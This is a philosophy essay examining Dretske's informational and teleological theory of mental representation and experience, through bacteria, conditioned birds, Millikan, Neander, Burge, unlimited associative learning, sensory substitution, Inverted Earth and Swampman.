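Dretske's most discussed example, in "Misrepresentation" (1986), is that of some marine bacteria containing tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align them like compass needles with the earth's magnetic field. In northern waters the field slopes down to the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, pointing the other way, the bacteria swim up and die.

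de Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, quotes Dretske as calling this "a plausible instance of misrepresentation", and also as finding "no reason to say that it is not performing its function". The two remarks sound contradictory, but they belong to successive steps of one argument. If the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, they fail to perform it near the bar magnet. We can also describe their function more modestly, as indicating the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, and they do that perfectly well while the bacterium swims to its death. Dretske could find nothing in so simple a creature to rule out the modest description.

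Another of Dretske's defences, which de Sá Pereira also discusses, is that the bacterium may represent oxygen by means of the magnetic field, just as a speedometer represents speed by means of a turning axle. De Sá Pereira is unconvinced, I think rightly, because nobody decided what the bacterium should represent, as the speedometer's maker did for the speedometer.

### New cues for the same object

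Dretske responded in 1986 by asking what sort of creature the modest description would not fit. Suppose an animal is in state R only when a certain pattern of light from a predator reaches its eye. R might then mean the predator or just the pattern of light.

If the predator's smell can also cause R in the animal, R no longer indicates the pattern of light, because R can occur without that pattern. For the same reason, R doesn't indicate the smell. R still indicates the predator, but it also indicates that either the light or the smell is present, and a sceptic can say that this is all R means.

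Dretske's appeal to learning is meant to refute the sceptic. An animal that learns by association can keep adding to the stimuli that trigger R, such as a rustle heard along with the smell, then another species' alarm call, with no fixed limit. In March R indicates "light or smell", and by June it indicates "light or smell or rustle", but it indicates the predator throughout. Dretske argues that if R has had one meaning all along, that meaning must be the predator. On this view, a capacity for associative learning is what lets a state represent a distant object and not merely the stimulus that reaches the animal.

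Slater's (1990) dissertation on Dretske and Fodor, *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that this appeal to learning and to a meaning that stays constant over time does not secure the possibility of error. The sceptic can reply to the appeal that one list of stimuli does stay constant, namely everything the animal already responds to or could come to respond to through association. This list is an awkward candidate for the content of R, but R can still indicate it. The sceptic can also say that R's meaning changed when the animal learned about the rustle.

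Even if the argument succeeds, it only helps determine which point on a causal chain the bird's state represents, such as the butterfly or the light that reaches the bird's eye from it. That leaves open whether the state represents only monarchs or also viceroys. If the bird also learns to recognise monarchs by their slow flight, and viceroys fly the same way, both species share the new cue. A cue that only one species has, such as the black line across a viceroy's hindwing, would distinguish them, but a bird that used it would stop avoiding viceroys, leaving no error to explain.

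### The learning period

In 1981 Dretske had dealt with error by separating the period in which an individual learns from the period after it. A state's content was whatever it carried information about during the learning period, so a child who later calls an aeroplane a bird is wrong. In a butterfly version of the case, a bird grows up on an island where all the monarchs are noxious and there are no viceroys. It learns to avoid monarchs, flies to the mainland and turns away from its first viceroy. On the 1981 theory, C should now be false.

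The first of Fodor's two objections is that nothing marks the end of the learning period. A teacher may announce that the lesson is over, but the announcement changes nothing in the child. The problem is worse with conditioning, because any meal can strengthen or weaken the link. A viceroy eaten in the third week is as much a part of the bird's training as a monarch eaten in the first. In Lockery and Stich's version, the bird ate viceroys while it was learning, so the division into periods does not help at all.

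His second objection is that C would have occurred if a viceroy had reached the island during the training, so C indicated all along that a monarch or a viceroy was in view.

This second objection is weaker against *Explaining Behavior*, where Dretske lets indication rest on local conditions, as with the doorbell. C can then indicate monarchs if no viceroys live on the island. It is unclear how far away the viceroys have to be, and whether it matters if a storm could carry one across. Dretske had already conceded that what we hold fixed in such cases is partly a pragmatic matter. But even if we settled these questions, another difficulty would remain. On an island where every orange-and-black butterfly is a monarch and every monarch is noxious, C indicates "orange-and-black butterfly", "monarch" and "noxious monarch" equally well, so its function has to determine which of them it represents.

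### What uses the state and what sets it off

Millikan looks for the answer in the mechanisms that use the state, which she calls its consumers. DeLancey explains in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that, for her, a representation's content is determined by how the creature uses it, not by how it comes about. The bacterium's magnets guide its swimming, and that swimming has helped bacteria only when it took them to water with little oxygen. The magnets therefore represent the direction of such water, and near the bar magnet they misrepresent it. Papineau applies the same test to the vervets' alarm calls. Turning away from a butterfly helps the bird when the butterfly is noxious, so by this test the bird's C is false 40 times in 100.

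Frequent errors aren't a problem for Millikan, because she doesn't require a state to be reliable before it can represent. She also rejects Dretske's strict notion of natural information. Chediak describes her argument with footprints. If two species leave identical prints, a print carries no information, on the strict notion, about which animal made it. But where only one of the species lives, other animals can still use the prints. Millikan thinks how often things occur together in an animal's own surroundings is what matters to it, and this correlation must be more than coincidence but need not be a law of nature. Chediak thinks Dretske could adopt this looser notion without much damage to his theory, and Dretske had already moved towards it in the doorbell example. Nicholas Shea would keep the role Millikan gives to consumers but also require the state to carry information of roughly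 this kind.

Millikan thinks the simplest representations both describe a situation and direct a response to it. She calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. On this view, the bird's C would mean something like "noxious butterfly there, leave it alone", with no separate belief and desire. This description fits better than "belief" for a state that controls a single movement.

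In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander looks at the other end of the process and asks what a sensory system has the function of responding to. The frog's visual cells respond to an object because it is small, dark and moving, not because it contains protein, which has no effect on them until the frog has eaten it. Selection preserved cells that respond to those visible features, so on her account the cells represent a small, dark, moving thing. This content is the thing in front of the frog, not the image in its eye, so de Sá Pereira isn't quite right to describe her as accepting the proximal stimulus (the stimulation at the animal's sense organs) as the content. Her account still allows for error. If brain damage makes a toad snap at large objects, its cells misrepresent them as small. But a healthy frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't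 food.

| | Content by what uses the state (Millikan) | Content by what the system responds to (Neander) |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium near a bar magnet | Water with little oxygen lies this way: false | The magnetic field points this way: true |
| Frog and pellet | There is food there: false | There is a small, dark, moving thing there: true |
| Bird and viceroy | There is a noxious butterfly there: false | There is an orange-and-black butterfly there: true |

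Neander's answer helps more in explaining how the frog's eye and brain work, or why the frog keeps snapping at pellets, while Millikan's helps more in explaining why frogs have such cells at all. Millikan, though, has to say why the content includes "food" but not "no heron", since a snap does the frog good only if the insect is nourishing, carries no parasite and isn't sitting in front of a heron. Neander has to accept that the starving flies were not mistaken.

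Dretske's theory gives some reason to say that the state represents what triggers it, because that is what the state indicates, and some reason to say that it represents whatever made the response useful, because that explains the state's function. The frog case lends some support to Godfrey-Smith's conclusion that the attempt to combine correlation and function fails.

### Usefulness and accuracy

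Tyler Burge rejects the whole approach in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). One of the two objections De Sá Pereira sets out is that talk of representation explains nothing extra about creatures like the bacterium. Once we have described what its magnets are sensitive to and how that sensitivity helps it survive, we explain nothing more by calling its states accurate or inaccurate. Burge thinks representation begins with perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of a thing's size, colour or position while the stimulation it causes changes. As a butterfly approaches a bird, its image on the bird's eye grows, but the bird can see the butterfly as staying the same size.

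His other objection is that biological functions concern practical success, which is different from accuracy. An animal that flees from a shadow when there is no predator may be doing exactly what its alarm system evolved to make it do.

Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, discusses the same thought under the name "better safe than sorry", and credits Stich with first making the point. In the butterfly example, suppose that eating a noxious butterfly lowers a bird's well-being by 10 units and passing up a good one lowers it by 1. A bird that turns away from all 100 butterflies loses 40 units. A choosier bird turns away from 50 of the 60 noxious butterflies and only 5 of the 40 good ones. It eats 10 noxious butterflies and passes up 5 good ones, so it loses 105 units. If both birds' states mean "noxious", the choosier bird is right in 50 of its 55 alarms,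 or 91%, against 60% for the other, yet it does much worse. Nanay, following Godfrey-Smith, distinguishes reliability in avoiding false alarms, which the choosier bird has more of, from reliability in avoiding misses, which the other bird has more of. Which kind is more useful depends on the surroundings.

De Sá Pereira concedes that bacteria don't represent anything, but replies to Burge that for many animals accuracy and biological success do go together. A tiger stalking a deer has to track the deer's position as both move. Only about one attempt in five succeeds, but almost none would if the tiger saw the deer in the wrong place. Nanay defends a similar exception for states that directly guide an action. An animal that eats apples can get by despite sometimes mistaking other things for apples, but once it reaches for an apple, it needs to be right about the apple's position, size and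 weight.

Burge could accept all of this, since accuracy can often be useful without being the same thing as usefulness. Dretske has a more direct answer, because the function he has in mind is to indicate something, not to keep the animal alive. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast and wakes its owner in time to catch a burglar has been useful, but it has still failed in its function of indicating fire. An animal can likewise benefit from a state that fails in its indicator function. This doesn't settle why we should say that the nervous bird's state has the function of indicating noxious butterflies, rather than butterflies that are noxious often enough to be worth avoiding. If its function is the second, the bird's 40 false alarms are not errors.

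If constancy already lets the bird's visual system keep track of the butterfly through changes of distance and light, then the bird represents the butterfly itself, not the light reaching its eye, before conditioning begins. In the terms of *Naturalizing the Mind*, that content is systemic. Associative learning could then build on it, whereas Dretske supposed in 1986 that learning had to supply it. This account doesn't cover animals that lack constancy, and the touch neurons that researchers conditioned in *Aplysia* show no sign of it.

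### Whether learning does better than evolution

The history of a learned state is easier to find out than that of an evolved one, but this does not make its content more definite. An experimenter can raise one group of birds with viceroys and another without, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs. Reward and punishment can only sort states by differences that affect what happens to the animal. If two properties always occur together in training, the training cannot determine which of them the state represents, so Fodor's point about flies and nuisances applies to a single bird as much as to a species.

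Learning does have the advantage that it can continue. A frog will snap at pellets all its life, but a rat can discover that pressing in a dim light brings nothing while pressing in a bright one brings food, and come to treat the two lights differently. When it does, we have some reason to call its earlier presses in the dim light mistakes, since the rat itself has corrected them. The advantage is smaller for avoidance. A bird that turns away from all 100 butterflies doesn't taste the 40 harmless ones, so avoiding them keeps it from correcting its errors, if they are errors.

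Some animals also learn what to expect, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did, and this offers a better way out of Lockery and Stich's dilemma. Suppose that experimenters got a bird used to the bitter taste of monarchs by putting it in other food, and that the bird then took the next monarch it saw. We could then reasonably credit the bird with two states. One represents an orange-and-black butterfly and is true in all 100 encounters. The other is an expectation that the butterfly will taste bad, which is false in 40 encounters, including those with viceroys. If the bird instead kept turning away out of habit, we would have no such reason to credit it with an expectation, and the choice between the two contents would remain open. Even the bird that took the monarch, though, has no state that is false of exactly the 20 viceroys, as Fred's belief that he is looking at a monarch would be.

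## Sensory experience, and which animals have it

A bird that turns away from a monarch presumably also sees it, so there is some way the butterfly looks to the bird. A systemic representation can't be enough for this, because a nervous system contains many that nobody experiences. In *Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske therefore holds that a systemic representation is an experience only if it can supply information to a system that forms acquired representations.

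### States that learning can use

The condition comes partly from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), by the British philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans thought that sensory information could guide an animal's movements without being conscious, and that it becomes conscious experience when it also goes to a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. Skokowski groups Dretske with Evans, and illustrates the condition with signals from the earliest stages of vision.

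According to a theory in David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), the visual system finds edges by working out where brightness changes most steeply. Suppose the brightness at six neighbouring points in an image is 10, 10, 12, 18, 20 and 20. The steps from each point to the next are 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, and the changes from each step to the next are 2, 4, −4 and −2. These changes switch from positive to negative at the steepest step, between 12 and 18, which is probably the edge of something. Marr called such a place a zero-crossing.

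If our eyes and brains contain detectors for zero-crossings, evolution presumably gave them that function, so their states are systemic representations. Yet someone looking at a table sees its edge but nothing that looks like a change of sign. Skokowski attributes this to the signals being at too low a level for learning to reach. A child who can learn to call the edge an edge still can't learn to recognise the zero-crossing that helped her see it.

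The example shows that a systemic function isn't enough for experience. It is weaker evidence that zero-crossings aren't experienced because they are unavailable to learning, since someone who thought that experience arises only late in visual processing would expect the same result.

Dretske's condition concerns what a state can do, so a newborn baby who has not yet learned anything from light may still see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) describes a driver who brakes at a red light while daydreaming, unaware of the colour or even braking. On Dretske's theory he could still have experienced red, because his visual state could have supplied a belief that the light was red. The condition applies to individual states, not whole animals. Sensors in our arteries continually register blood pressure, and the body uses their signals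 to correct it, but we don't feel the readings.

### An insect, a sea slug and a plant

A creature that could not learn would have no acquired representations for its senses to supply with information. By Dretske's condition, it would therefore have no experiences, however good its evolved senses were.

One of Dretske's own examples fits this condition badly. It is a parasite, discussed by McIntyre, that attaches to a host only if the host's surface is at almost exactly 18°C. Dretske says that anyone who knows what it is to be at 18°C knows all there is to know about the quality of the parasite's experience. But nothing in the description suggests that the parasite can learn. If it attaches by reflex, its state has a content, but by Dretske's condition the parasite has no experience.

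Bill Hansson and colleagues reported in 1997 that moths of one noctuid species learned to extend the proboscis, their feeding tube, in response to an odour that had preceded sugar water. The moth's states of smell can therefore supply acquired representations, so they pass the test for experience. The states that respond to a bat's cries also pass if the moth can learn from those cries. If its ears affect only its escape movements, the moth flees from bats without experiencing their sound, although it may experience the smell of flowers.

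The sea slug *Aplysia* is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as an acquired representation. The neurons that register touch on its siphon gain more control over its gill when a shock follows the touch. If any function acquired through an individual's learning is enough, the slug may feel the touch. If the state must provide input to thought, as Evans required, the slug probably feels nothing, since the gill experiments give no evidence that it thinks.

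Dretske's claim that bees experience movement suggests the undemanding reading, but in 1981 he held that a system can see only if it can know, which suggests the stricter one.

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported an experiment in which they trained pea seedlings in a Y-shaped maze, using a fan's breeze to signal which arm light would come from. When they later ran the fan alone, most seedlings grew towards the arm where, given their training, the breeze signalled light. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants, scoring them without knowing how each had been trained, and found no evidence of learning. On present evidence, then, peas fail Dretske's test. If peas were shown to learn, the undemanding reading would give us a reason to credit them with experience. A defender who finds that absurd can make thought a requirement for experience, but would then have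 to show that bees think before crediting them with experience.

It is also hard to show that an animal cannot learn. *Assessing circuit function in the developing Xenopus tadpole* (2026) lists zebrafish, fruit flies, pigs and primates among the animals for which researchers have good tests of associative learning, and reports that earlier researchers struggled to condition tadpoles reliably. A tadpole that fails such a test may be unable to learn, or the test may not suit tadpoles.

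### Open-ended learning as a mark of consciousness

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka also connect experience with learning, but they require much more than simple conditioning. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) proposes that "unlimited associative learning" marks the point in evolution at which animals became sentient. By sentience they mean any felt experience, whether of the surroundings, the inside of the body or the body's position.

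Their method comes from research on the origin of life. As *Consciousness* (2025) explains, the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti listed eight capacities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, that most scientists would accept as jointly sufficient for life. He then looked for one observable trait that a system could have only if it had all eight, and chose open-ended heredity, the capacity to produce lineages that vary in a vast number of ways.

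Ginsburg and Jablonka drew up a similar list for consciousness. According to *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* (2023), it includes combining features into a unified whole while keeping them distinct, making information available throughout the brain, holding information over time, attention, flexible values, and a distinction between self and other. Open-ended learning is supposed to require everything on the list. To show it, an animal must be able to do several things that simple conditioning does not demand:

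- It learns about new combinations, for example that a blue light together with a certain smell means food although neither does alone.
- It learns from a signal that has ended some time before the reward or punishment comes, which psychologists call trace conditioning.
- It builds on earlier learning. If a bell has come to mean food, a light that precedes the bell can come to matter too. This is second-order conditioning.
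- It quickly changes the value it gives to a signal or an action when circumstances change.

Ginsburg and Jablonka find this kind of learning in most vertebrates, in some arthropods, including bees, and in octopuses and their relatives. The evidence for bees is good. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to choose whichever of two colours matched one they had just seen. The bees transferred the matching rule from colours to patterns, and from smells to colours. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues let bumblebees see but not touch cubes and spheres, with sugar at only one of the shapes. In the dark, the bees could then find the shape that had offered sugar by touch. Fruit flies meet at least part of the standard. Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed in 2022 that flies can learn to associate a visual signal with a punishment that comes after the signal has ended, and that a distraction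 during the gap disrupts the brain activity that bridges it.

Simpler animals show parts of the pattern. In 2023 Jan Bielecki and colleagues found that box jellyfish, which have no central brain, learn to use faint visual contrasts to avoid obstacles they have bumped into. *Aplysia* shows second-order conditioning. In 1998 Robert Hawkins and colleagues obtained it even in a preparation of little more than the gill, the siphon and the nerve cells that serve them. A single item on the list is therefore weak evidence, and the proposal depends on the items occurring together.

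"Unlimited" may also overstate what animals can do. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) reports that animals remember the order of stimuli poorly, and that the demands of learning sequences can grow exponentially with their length. For example, ten stimuli can form 100,000 sequences of five. This limits the proposal but doesn't refute it, because an animal could still learn about a vast range of combinations in which order does not matter.

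The proposal differs from Dretske's in its reasons as well as its standard. For Dretske, supplying a learning system is part of what makes a state an experience. Ginsburg and Jablonka treat open-ended learning as evidence of other capacities, which make up consciousness. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, therefore call it a "transition marker". An animal without the marker might still be conscious, much as a mule is alive although it leaves no descendants, whereas on Dretske's view an animal that could not learn at all could not be conscious.

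| | Dretske, if any learned function is enough | Dretske, if the state must supply thought | Ginsburg and Jablonka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | Has experiences | Depends on whether bees think | Good evidence of experience |
| *Aplysia* | Probably has experiences | Probably has none | Some of the pattern, so no good evidence |
| Pea seedling | None, unless someone shows that it learns | None | No evidence |

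It is unclear whether open-ended learning requires consciousness. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022) takes no firm position, but notes that the hippocampus and a neighbouring region, perhaps the clearest case of brain structures adapted for flexible learning, might work largely unconsciously. *How to Live in the Moment* (2025) argues that evolutionary reasoning can suggest what consciousness is for, but that only experiments on people and other animals can test the suggestion. The same limit applies to Dretske, who offers no experiment to show that the states that serve learning are the ones we experience.

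### Does evolution fix what we experience?

Dretske also claims that a species' history determines "how things look, sound, and feel at the most basic (phenomenal) level" (quoted in Jun 2015, *Dretske on Introspection and Knowledge*). On this view, the quality of an experience is whatever property it represents. Fernández describes these qualities as the properties the object would have if the sensory system were working correctly.

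It follows that we can know the quality of another animal's experience by studying what its senses are for. Dogfish sense electric fields, and Dretske holds that if a scientist knows exactly what a certain kind of field is, she knows the quality of the dogfish's experience of it. He grants that she could not know everything about being a dogfish, because she cannot share the rest of its mental life.

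McIntyre objects that the same water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other. The water has one temperature, so if both hands represent its temperature, two qualities correspond to one property. Dretske could say that at least one hand misrepresents the water. A better answer is that the skin has the function of indicating something other than the water's temperature, such as whether the skin is gaining or losing heat. A hand that has been in ice gains heat from the water, while one that has been in a hot bath loses it, so both representations would be correct.

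A more general problem is that nothing in the world may have the colours we experience things as having. Mendelovici (2012) argues in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* that theories like Dretske's can hardly allow for this possibility. If no object was ever red in the way we experience things as red, no ancestral state indicated redness, and selection could not have given any state the function of indicating it. Dretske has to say that our experiences of red represent some property objects do have, such as a way of reflecting light, even if redness doesn't strike us that way.

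Experiments in which individuals' senses change test the claim more directly. In a 1991 study, Avi Karni and Dov Sagi briefly showed observers a screen of short horizontal lines containing a vertical or horizontal row of three diagonal lines. A second pattern followed to interrupt processing, and the observers had to say which way the row ran. After several days of practice, they could do this when the second pattern followed much sooner. The improvement mostly disappeared when the row moved to another part of the visual field, or when the observers used the untrained eye. Since beliefs are not confined to one eye, this suggests that practice changed an early stage of vision.

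Dretske can reply that the observers' visual systems already had the function of indicating which way lines run, and that practice helped them do it faster. Similarly, a mechanic who oils a speedometer's sticking pointer does not change what the speedometer represents. In other cases, training seems not to change the senses. Chi-Tat Law and Joshua Gold trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. They reported in 2008 that cells in an area specialised for motion responded much as before, while responses changed in a later area that links what the monkey sees to its eye movements. This fits Dretske's 1981 account of how Klüver's monkeys learned. But Aniek Schoups and colleagues had found in 2001 that training monkeys to judge the tilt of lines did change cells in the primary visual cortex. The reply about precision also covers this result, provided the cells still have the function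 of indicating tilt.

Sensory substitution appears to produce a larger change. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues seated blind volunteers in a dentist's chair with a square array of 400 small vibrators in its back. A video camera drove the vibrators, so the pattern on the volunteer's skin matched the shapes in front of the camera. After training, the volunteers could recognise familiar objects. Those who moved the camera themselves came to describe the objects as in front of them, not on their backs.

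If the volunteers came to see the objects, their individual training gave touch a kind of experience it did not evolve to provide. Dretske's distinction allows another description, in which the volunteers still felt pressure on their skin and learned to use it to judge what was in front of them. The skin's state would then be like the reading on the blank speedometer, which registers wheel rotation and represents speed because of the buyer's markings. The volunteers could still notice the vibrations if they attended to them, which favours this description.

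In a later experiment, reported in 2006, Ron Kupers and colleagues trained people to use a similar device that stimulates the tongue, then applied magnetic pulses to the back of the head, over the visual cortex. Some of the blind participants felt tingling on the tongue. The sensation was one of touch, even though the pulses acted on a part of the brain that evolved for vision. Dretske would expect this if the quality of an experience depends on the sense the signals come from.

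Experiments on ferrets show that an area of cortex can change its function even more completely. In a study published in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur operated on newborn ferrets so that, on one side of the brain, nerve fibres from the eye grew into the relay that normally serves hearing. As the animals grew, cells in the auditory cortex on that side came to respond to light and formed a map of the visual field. The researchers then taught the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. During this training, they showed lights only where the normal side of the brain would receive them. When they later showed a light that only the rewired side could receive, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets could also distinguish striped patterns with the rewired side, though less finely than normal ferrets can.

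The ferrets' ancestors never benefited from their auditory cortex responding to light. If a state's systemic function depends on where in the brain it occurs, the states that light produced in the ferrets' auditory cortex have the function of indicating sounds, and the ferrets should have experienced the light as a sound. Their choice of spout suggests they did not.

A defender can say that the relevant system is the whole pathway that begins at the eye, wherever its fibres end up, and that this pathway evolved to indicate light. A defender can also say that cortex evolved to organise itself around whatever signals reach it. Evolution would then supply a general rule, and the signals an individual receives during development would determine what each state represents. Both answers are reasonable, but the second makes the content of an experience depend partly on the individual's history.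 Dretske would have to count that history as development rather than learning, and the two are hard to separate when cortex organises itself around its input.

### Inverted Earth

In a 1990 paper, Ned Block devised a thought experiment meant to show that the quality of an experience cannot be what the experience represents. He imagined a planet, Inverted Earth, where everything has the opposite colour to the one it has on Earth, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The people there also use colour words the other way round, so they call their yellow sky "blue".

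Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, divides the story into stages. A man spends an ordinary day on Earth. During the night, scientists put colour-inverting lenses in his eyes and take him to a matching place on Inverted Earth. When he looks at the yellow sky in the morning, the lenses invert its colour, so his brain enters the same state as when he used to look at a blue sky. He notices no difference and lives there for the rest of his life.

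Block claims that after enough time this state will come to represent yellow, because yellow things normally cause it. Yet the sky looks to the traveller just as it always did, and he would say so if asked. If both claims are right, the content of his experience has changed while its quality has stayed the same.

Dretske's theory gives him a reason to reject the first claim. The state got its function from the traveller's ancestors, who lived under a blue sky, and living on another planet doesn't change that, however long he stays. His experience therefore still falsely represents the sky as blue whenever he looks up.

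His words and beliefs can change, though. After decades of talking to his neighbours about the sky, he probably means yellow by "blue", as they do. Speaks reports Macpherson's worry that this leaves an implausible mismatch between what the traveller experiences and what he believes. Distinguishing systemic from acquired representations makes the mismatch less mysterious. If the owner of a car fits smaller wheels and a mechanic then repaints the dial to suit them, the pointer's position is false as a systemic representation and correct as an acquired one. The same is true of the traveller's experience. It is still uncomfortable to say that a man who gets on perfectly well, and whose colour beliefs are nearly all true, misperceives the colour of almost everything he sees.

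In 1998, Block responded by imagining a different traveller, a molecular duplicate of a person that had formed by chance and so had no ancestors to fix the contents of its experiences. Michael Tye, who defends a theory close to Dretske's, tried to account for both travellers by arguing that content depends on the best conditions for seeing, which for both would be life on Earth without the lenses. Speaks asks what Tye would say about a duplicate that first forms on Inverted Earth, already wearing the lenses.

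Others accept that the content changes and say that the quality changes with it. Tye raised a difficulty for this reply. The meaning of a person's thoughts may change gradually, but it is hard to describe a gradual change from a sky that looks blue to one that looks yellow. If the sky looked green halfway through, the traveller's experience would have the quality of green although nothing had given his state the content green, so quality and content would again not match.

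Dretske avoids this difficulty for the traveller but faces it again with the traveller's descendants. Suppose they inherit eyes that invert colours as the lenses did, and for a million years those who can pick out yellow fruit leave more offspring. The brain state that once had the function of indicating blue would come to have the function of indicating yellow. On Dretske's theory, the later generations would experience yellow in the same brain state in which the traveller experienced blue.

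Dretske accepts such consequences. He holds that two people with physically identical brains could have different experiences, a view he calls phenomenal externalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out two arguments that sensory qualities depend on things outside the head, but calls them "not very strong". A further difficulty is that functions change slowly under selection, so for thousands of years there might be no fact about whether the state had the function of indicating blue or yellow. We can accept that there is no exact moment at which a rat's state gains its function, but it is much harder to accept that there was no fact about how the sky looked to people in the intermediate generations.

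### What a conditioned response can show

Before the First World War, Karl von Frisch showed that honeybees could learn to visit a blue card for sugar water and to pick it out from cards in many shades of grey. Since some of the greys matched the blue in brightness, the bees must have had some state that depended on the card's colour. Conditioning is good at establishing this kind of fact. But the experiment would have had the same result if blue cards had put the bees into the state that yellow cards now do, because the bees would have learned to use that state instead.

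Many philosophers think this leaves open how the blue card looks to a bee. Dretske thinks it largely settles the question, because if the bee's state is an experience, biologists who find out what it has the function of indicating also know its quality.

Conditioning does not settle the separate question of whether the state is an experience at all. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025) reports Irina Mikhalevich's observation that there are few agreed tests of whether a species is conscious. People acquire some conditioned responses to things they do not consciously see, so these responses are an inconclusive test, though they would be an easy one to apply. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites experiments by Ottmar Lipp and colleagues, who showed people pictures of snakes and wallabies while a stronger image in the other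 eye kept the pictures out of awareness. The people still acquired a fear response to the kind of picture that the experimenters had paired with an unpleasant stimulus.

Operant conditioning, Dretske's own model, can even take place without a brain. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats, so that the brain had no connection with the hind legs. One hind leg got a shock whenever it hung down, and the rats came to hold it up. Rats that got the same shocks regardless of the leg's position did not. A state in the cord that indicated the leg's position had apparently gained control of a movement because of what it indicated. Few people would conclude that the severed part of the cord felt anything. A defender of Dretske who also thinks it felt nothing has to require that the system an experience supplies with information have more than a learned function.

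Researchers can compare the two kinds of learning in the same animal. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex have blindsight, a condition in which they say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet point to lights there far more accurately than chance. In a study published in 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys with similar damage on one side of the brain. The monkeys had learned to touch lights wherever they appeared, and did this well even in the affected part of the field. The researchers then gave them a task in which half the trials had no light, and trained them to press a separate panel on those trials. When a light appeared in the affected part, the monkeys usually pressed the panel for "no light".

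The lights therefore put the monkeys into states that could guide a trained reach but did not lead them to treat a light as present. If the monkeys' second response is a fair guide to what they saw, states they did not experience controlled a learned movement. Dretske's condition would then have to require a kind of learning that can also guide the choice between "light" and "no light".

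## Duplicates and copies: whether history is really needed

On Dretske's theory, an animal's systemic and acquired functions both depend on the past. A perfect duplicate with no past would therefore have neither, although it would do as well as the animal in every test.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined such a duplicate in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write articles on philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone, and that he has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes.

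In 1984, before Davidson introduced Swampman, Ruth Millikan described a similar double. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she explains that she and Davidson had different reasons for denying that such doubles have thoughts. Davidson's reason was that Swampman has had no dealings with the world, while hers was mainly that the double has no evolutionary history.

In the fifth chapter of *Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske accepts that, on his theory, Swampman would have no thoughts, because he has learned nothing, and no experiences, because his senses did not evolve. If Swampman stubbed his toe on a root, he would cry out and hop about but feel no pain.

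### Identical speedometers

Dretske supports this with physically identical speedometers built for tyres of different sizes. Suppose one factory designs a speedometer with a blank dial for cars that move 1.9 metres with each turn of the wheels, and another designs an identical one for cars that move 1.7 metres. In both, the pointer stands at two o'clock when the wheels turn 10 times a second. That position represents 68.4 km/h on the first factory's instrument and 61.2 km/h on the second's.

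Now a garage installs the first speedometer in one car and the second in another, identical car, both with the larger wheels. When both cars travel at 68.4 km/h, both pointers stand at two o'clock. The first speedometer is right and the second is wrong, although the instruments, cars and speeds are the same and only the instruments' histories differ.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes a related example that Dretske published in 1996. A whirlwind assembles, by chance, a car that matches his Toyota Tercel molecule for molecule. Its fuel gauge needle moves as the tank empties, but nobody made the gauge to indicate fuel, so Dretske expects us to agree that the gauge represents nothing. He then invites us to say the same of Swampman.

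These cases show that two physically identical things can differ in what they represent. But the functions of speedometers and fuel gauges are conventional, so they depend on people outside the instrument. A fuel gauge also has nothing like the pain that Swampman seems to feel when he stubs his toe, so the analogy is more persuasive about his thoughts than about his experiences.

Dretske has a separate argument for people who accept that history affects what someone thinks but not how things look or feel to him. As Skokowski explains it, a person can be aware that he is having an experience of red only if he has the concept of red, and his concepts depend on his history. So we can't assume that physically identical people would be aware of the same qualities in their experience. This shows at most that a difference in experience could go unnoticed, not that history produces such differences,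 and Dretske himself holds that a child experiences red before she has the concept.

### The objection and the case for accepting its result

The objection to Dretske runs as follows:

1. On his theory, thoughts need functions that come from the individual's learning, and experiences need functions that come from evolution.
2. Swampman has learned nothing and has no ancestors.
3. So, on Dretske's theory, Swampman has no thoughts or experiences when he first appears.
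4. But Swampman's brain is in the same state as Davidson's was, and he behaves in the same way, so he does have thoughts and experiences.
5. So Dretske's theory is false.

Dretske accepts the third claim and denies the fourth. To justify this position, he needs a reason to think that having a brain like Davidson's isn't enough.

Millikan gives a reason to think that what a thought is about depends on history. Suppose someone says that a state of Swampman's brain is about Davidson's wife because she would set it off. Her sister Elise, seen across a garden, might also set it off, and so would a stranger in Australia who looks just like Davidson's wife, if the stranger moved to Berkeley. Davidson's wife herself wouldn't set it off if she were disguised well enough. We need some basis for discounting these cases as mistakes or unusual circumstances, and Millikan argues that Swampman's present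 abilities don't provide one. Davidson's history with his wife helps to provide one in his case.

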